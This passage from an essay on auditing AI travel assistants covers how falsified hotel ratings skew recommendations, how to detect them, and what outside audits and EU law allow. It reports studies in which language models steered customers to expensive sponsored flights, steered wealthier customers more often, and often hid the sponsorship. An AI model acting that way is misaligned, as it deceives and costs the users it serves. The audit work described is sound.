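7. It keeps the new ratings from each arm apart, so that neither assistant learns from the other's users.

The fourth step identifies the affected guests, so the company can limit the comparison to them. It then needs about 32,000 bookings per arm instead of 160,000.

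Even before anybody leaves a rating, the recorded pairs show how often the suspect ratings change a recommendation and whose hotels benefit. If the two assistants almost always agree, the suspect ratings cannot be doing guests much harm, and the company can stop testing.

Finding clean data is harder than running the test.

| Possible source | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Ratings from before the distortion began | Out of date, and none exist if the distortion was there from the start |
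| Ratings tied to a payment for the stay | The chain may have refunded the guest privately |
| Paid guests who do not know the purpose of the study | Expensive, and their tastes may be unusual |
| Ratings from cities where the chain has no hotels | They show what travellers value, but not what the chain's own hotels are like |

The last source can still help, because an assistant could learn from other cities how much people care about quiet or a short walk to the station, then apply those preferences to measured facts about the chain's hotels.

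Data that are only partly clean make the test less sensitive. If half the effect of the distortion remains in the clean copy, the test measures about half the true difference and needs four times as many users to detect it. The company can check how much its cleaning procedure would miss by planting false ratings in a private copy of the data and counting how many remain after cleaning. This doesn't require showing any user the result.

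### Checking the ratings themselves

Looking for false ratings can take much less work than looking for their effect on users. It is easier if the company keeps a provenance record, which stores the account and date for each rating, the booking and payment behind it, any reward the rater received, and the firm that hired the rater, if there was one. The company can then remove one source at a time, retrain the assistant and see what changes. If a source supplies 2% of the ratings but causes the assistant to send a fifth of users to one chain, the company should look at it closely. This would not prove that the ratings are false, because a few honest ratings can also decide a close ranking.

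A payment record alone would not expose reviews like those that sellers bought on Amazon, which had genuine purchases behind them.

Comparing groups of raters can reveal false ratings without a clean copy of the data. In the earlier example, honest guests gave the chain's hotel 3.5 stars, and false five-star ratings made up 20% of the total. Suppose that half the honest ratings have a payment record and none of the false ones do. Ratings with a payment record then average 3.5, and those without one average 4.0. Honest groups can differ too, since business travellers and families want different things. It is therefore more useful to compare this gap with the same gap at other hotels.

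A third check compares ratings with facts that the chain cannot edit, such as inspection reports, room sizes and noise levels. The company uses other hotels to estimate how these facts relate to ratings, then predicts a rating for each of the chain's hotels. Suppose such predictions typically miss by 0.4 stars. A single hotel rated 0.3 stars above its prediction would not stand out. But if the chain has 100 hotels and their errors are independent, the standard error of the average is 0.04 stars, and an average excess of 0.3 is more than seven standard errors. The company should therefore group hotels by owner before it looks for anomalies. A chain with unusually friendly staff would also stand out, so this check alone cannot show that the ratings are distorted.

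To follow up the lead, the company or a consumer group could pay people to stay in the chain's hotels and in comparable ones, without telling them why, and check whether their ratings fall further below the recorded averages at the chain's hotels than at the others. About 180 stays at the chain's hotels and 180 at the others are enough to detect an inflation of 0.3 stars. At $150 a night, the stays would cost $54,000, while an outsider would need $48 million to detect the resulting drop in satisfaction across all users.

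Testing for inflated ratings takes far less effort than testing for worse guest experiences because the false ratings raise the chain's score by 0.3 stars but lower the average guest's experience by only 0.01. The ratings test can show that ratings are too high, but not who inflated them or whether anyone ended up in a worse hotel.

### Testing recommendations from outside

Outsiders can also test an assistant's recommendations without asking any users. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants. The instructions suggested, but did not require, that the assistant favour certain airlines that paid commission. The assistant had to recommend either a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

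The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. They picked the sponsored airlines at random each time, which kept any brand preference in a model from biasing the results. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% |
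| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64% on average) than to those who seemed poor (49%). No single customer could have seen this difference, because each gets only one recommendation.

In a further test, Wu and colleagues varied the commission and the customer's wealth, and fitted this model:

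log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) / w + γ × r × sponsored price,

where w is the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. A higher α means a stronger general lean towards sponsored flights, β is the weight on the customer's cost, and γ is the weight on the company's commission. Most models leaned towards the sponsored flight and responded to the customer's wealth, but their response to the commission rate was less consistent. An auditor who looked only for recommendations that rise with the commission could therefore miss the bias.

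When a customer asked for a specific unsponsored flight, the models often also mentioned a sponsored one. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so a customer who checked every stated fact would have found nothing wrong. But when a model mentioned the sponsored flight, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, according to the April 2026 version of the paper, or 55% according to Portfolio.

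Telling a model to act only in the customer's interests did not always help. With that instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A company that tries to correct a bias with an instruction should therefore repeat the test afterwards.

A customer can get better recommendations by first asking for a neutral comparison table. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight test on ten open models and on the two of the original 23 that they could still reach. With this request, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open models and from 53.0% to zero on the other two. The table shows the hidden option, and anyone can compare two prices. It would help less against signal capture, because a table of hotels would repeat the false ratings.

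Maier and colleagues also found three faults in their own test software, each of which had shifted a result by tens of percentage points. Outside audits therefore need repeating, preferably by someone else, before anyone relies on their exact figures. *TourMart* (2026), which tests AI travel agents for commission-driven steering, has so far covered only agents built on Qwen and Llama models, and it leaves an evaluation with human participants for later.

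In the flight test, the researchers knew which flight was sponsored, and they knew which was better because they had made one cheaper and otherwise equivalent. An auditor of the captured travel assistant knows neither. She could give the assistant two identical hotel descriptions, swap the names and see whether it still recommends the chain. But it might recommend the chain because honest guests have praised its service for years, so she would still need an independent measure of quality. If she uses only pairs where one option is plainly better, such as the same room at two prices, the result will be hard to dispute, but she will miss most of the $10 losses.

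### Simulated accounts and merchants' data

Some patterns appear only when a researcher compares many accounts. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes a study the three published in August with Ro Encarnación. The researchers created 91 "sock puppets", accounts for invented people whose neighbourhoods differed in income and racial make-up. More than 127,000 conversations produced 3,602 ads.

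Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to receive ads. For each extra $1,000 of median household income, the odds of receiving an ad were multiplied by 0.98, so a $20,000 increase lowers the odds by about a third. The study found no significant effect of race, but the sample was too small to rule one out. The researchers could not tell why income mattered and do not claim that OpenAI targets poorer people. The ads were clearly separate from the answers, so the result concerns who sees advertising, not whether the advice is biased.

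Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze used data from merchants instead. Their working paper covers 1,898 online shops and nearly ten billion visits, according to PRLeap's *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026). They asked whether unpaid visits from ChatGPT's answers fell after OpenAI introduced ads. For each shop, they compared those visits with unpaid visits from search engines, then compared countries where ads had started with the European Union, where ads began only after the study period.

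Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S.* reports that unpaid referrals fell by an estimated 5.9% over the first 13 weeks, with a range from −12.6% to +1.2%, which includes no change. Adjusting for ChatGPT's faster growth in North America gave estimates between −7.2% and −8.4%, with ranges that excluded zero. Kaiser and Schulze conclude that referrals fell moderately, by about 6–8%.

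The comparison with the EU is the weak point because it assumes that referrals in both regions would have followed the same trend without ads. A combined test on the period before the ads found no clear difference, but four of the five groups of countries failed the test individually. The combined test also flagged 49 of 100 simulated launches in which no ads had run. Either the regions' trends often diverge for other reasons, or the test often produces false positives.

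The fall in referrals, if real, may have several causes, such as people using ChatGPT less for shopping or clicking an ad instead of a link in the answer. The share of visitors who bought something hardly changed, so there is no sign that the remaining recommendations suited people less. The study shows that outsiders can investigate ChatGPT using records that OpenAI does not control, though it is not evidence of signal capture. OpenAI's trust metrics had shown no effect from the ads, but referrals could fall without any user reporting less trust.

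### Who can get access

Legal limits and platforms' unwillingness to cooperate force most outside audits to treat a system as a black box, according to *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026). Auditors can see what the system recommends but not the ratings or the model behind it. Even simulated accounts can carry a legal risk because they rely on false identities, a problem that *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) examines.

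The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 gives outsiders some rights:

- **Article 27** requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions.
- **Article 38** requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user.
- **Article 40** lets regulators demand data from these very large services, and lets approved researchers obtain data to study systemic risks in the EU.

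Article 27 would not expose the hotel chain, because a company can truthfully say that it ranks hotels by guests' ratings without knowing that some are false. The version without profiling that Article 38 requires may learn from the same ratings. Article 40 is more useful because it could give researchers the dates and accounts behind suspicious ratings. Detailed rules for researchers' access took effect in October 2025. A service can still ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security risk.

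The Act has no separate category for chatbots. A service counts as very large only if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the European Commission designates it. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. In early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it, and any later decision will appear in the Commission's public list of designated services. Designation as a search engine would make Articles 38 and 40 apply, but not Article 27, which covers platforms. Without designation, researchers have no right to ChatGPT's data under Article 40.

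A researcher who suspects false hotel ratings may do better to approach the travel site where they appeared. The European Commission designated Booking.com as a very large online platform in 2023, and the systemic risks covered by the Digital Services Act include harm to consumer protection.

Outsiders with access to the data still cannot retrain an assistant or assign users to it, so only the company can run some tests.

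| Test | Can outsiders run it alone? | Does it need clean data? | Who decides what is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two described hotels | Only if they know the counterfactual option | Yes, to find that option | The guest |
| Rating after the outcome is known | Yes, with their own panel | No | The guest |
| Holdout with a clean arm | No | Yes | Whoever chooses the measure |
| Flight test with one plainly better option | Yes | No | The researcher |
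| Paid stays compared with recorded ratings | Yes, if the ratings are public | No | The paid guests |

Running the holdout might help the company improve its recommendations and win customers, but it could also show that the assistant cost users $20 million, which could help them sue. If complaints are few and satisfaction scores are steady, a manager can easily decide not to run it.
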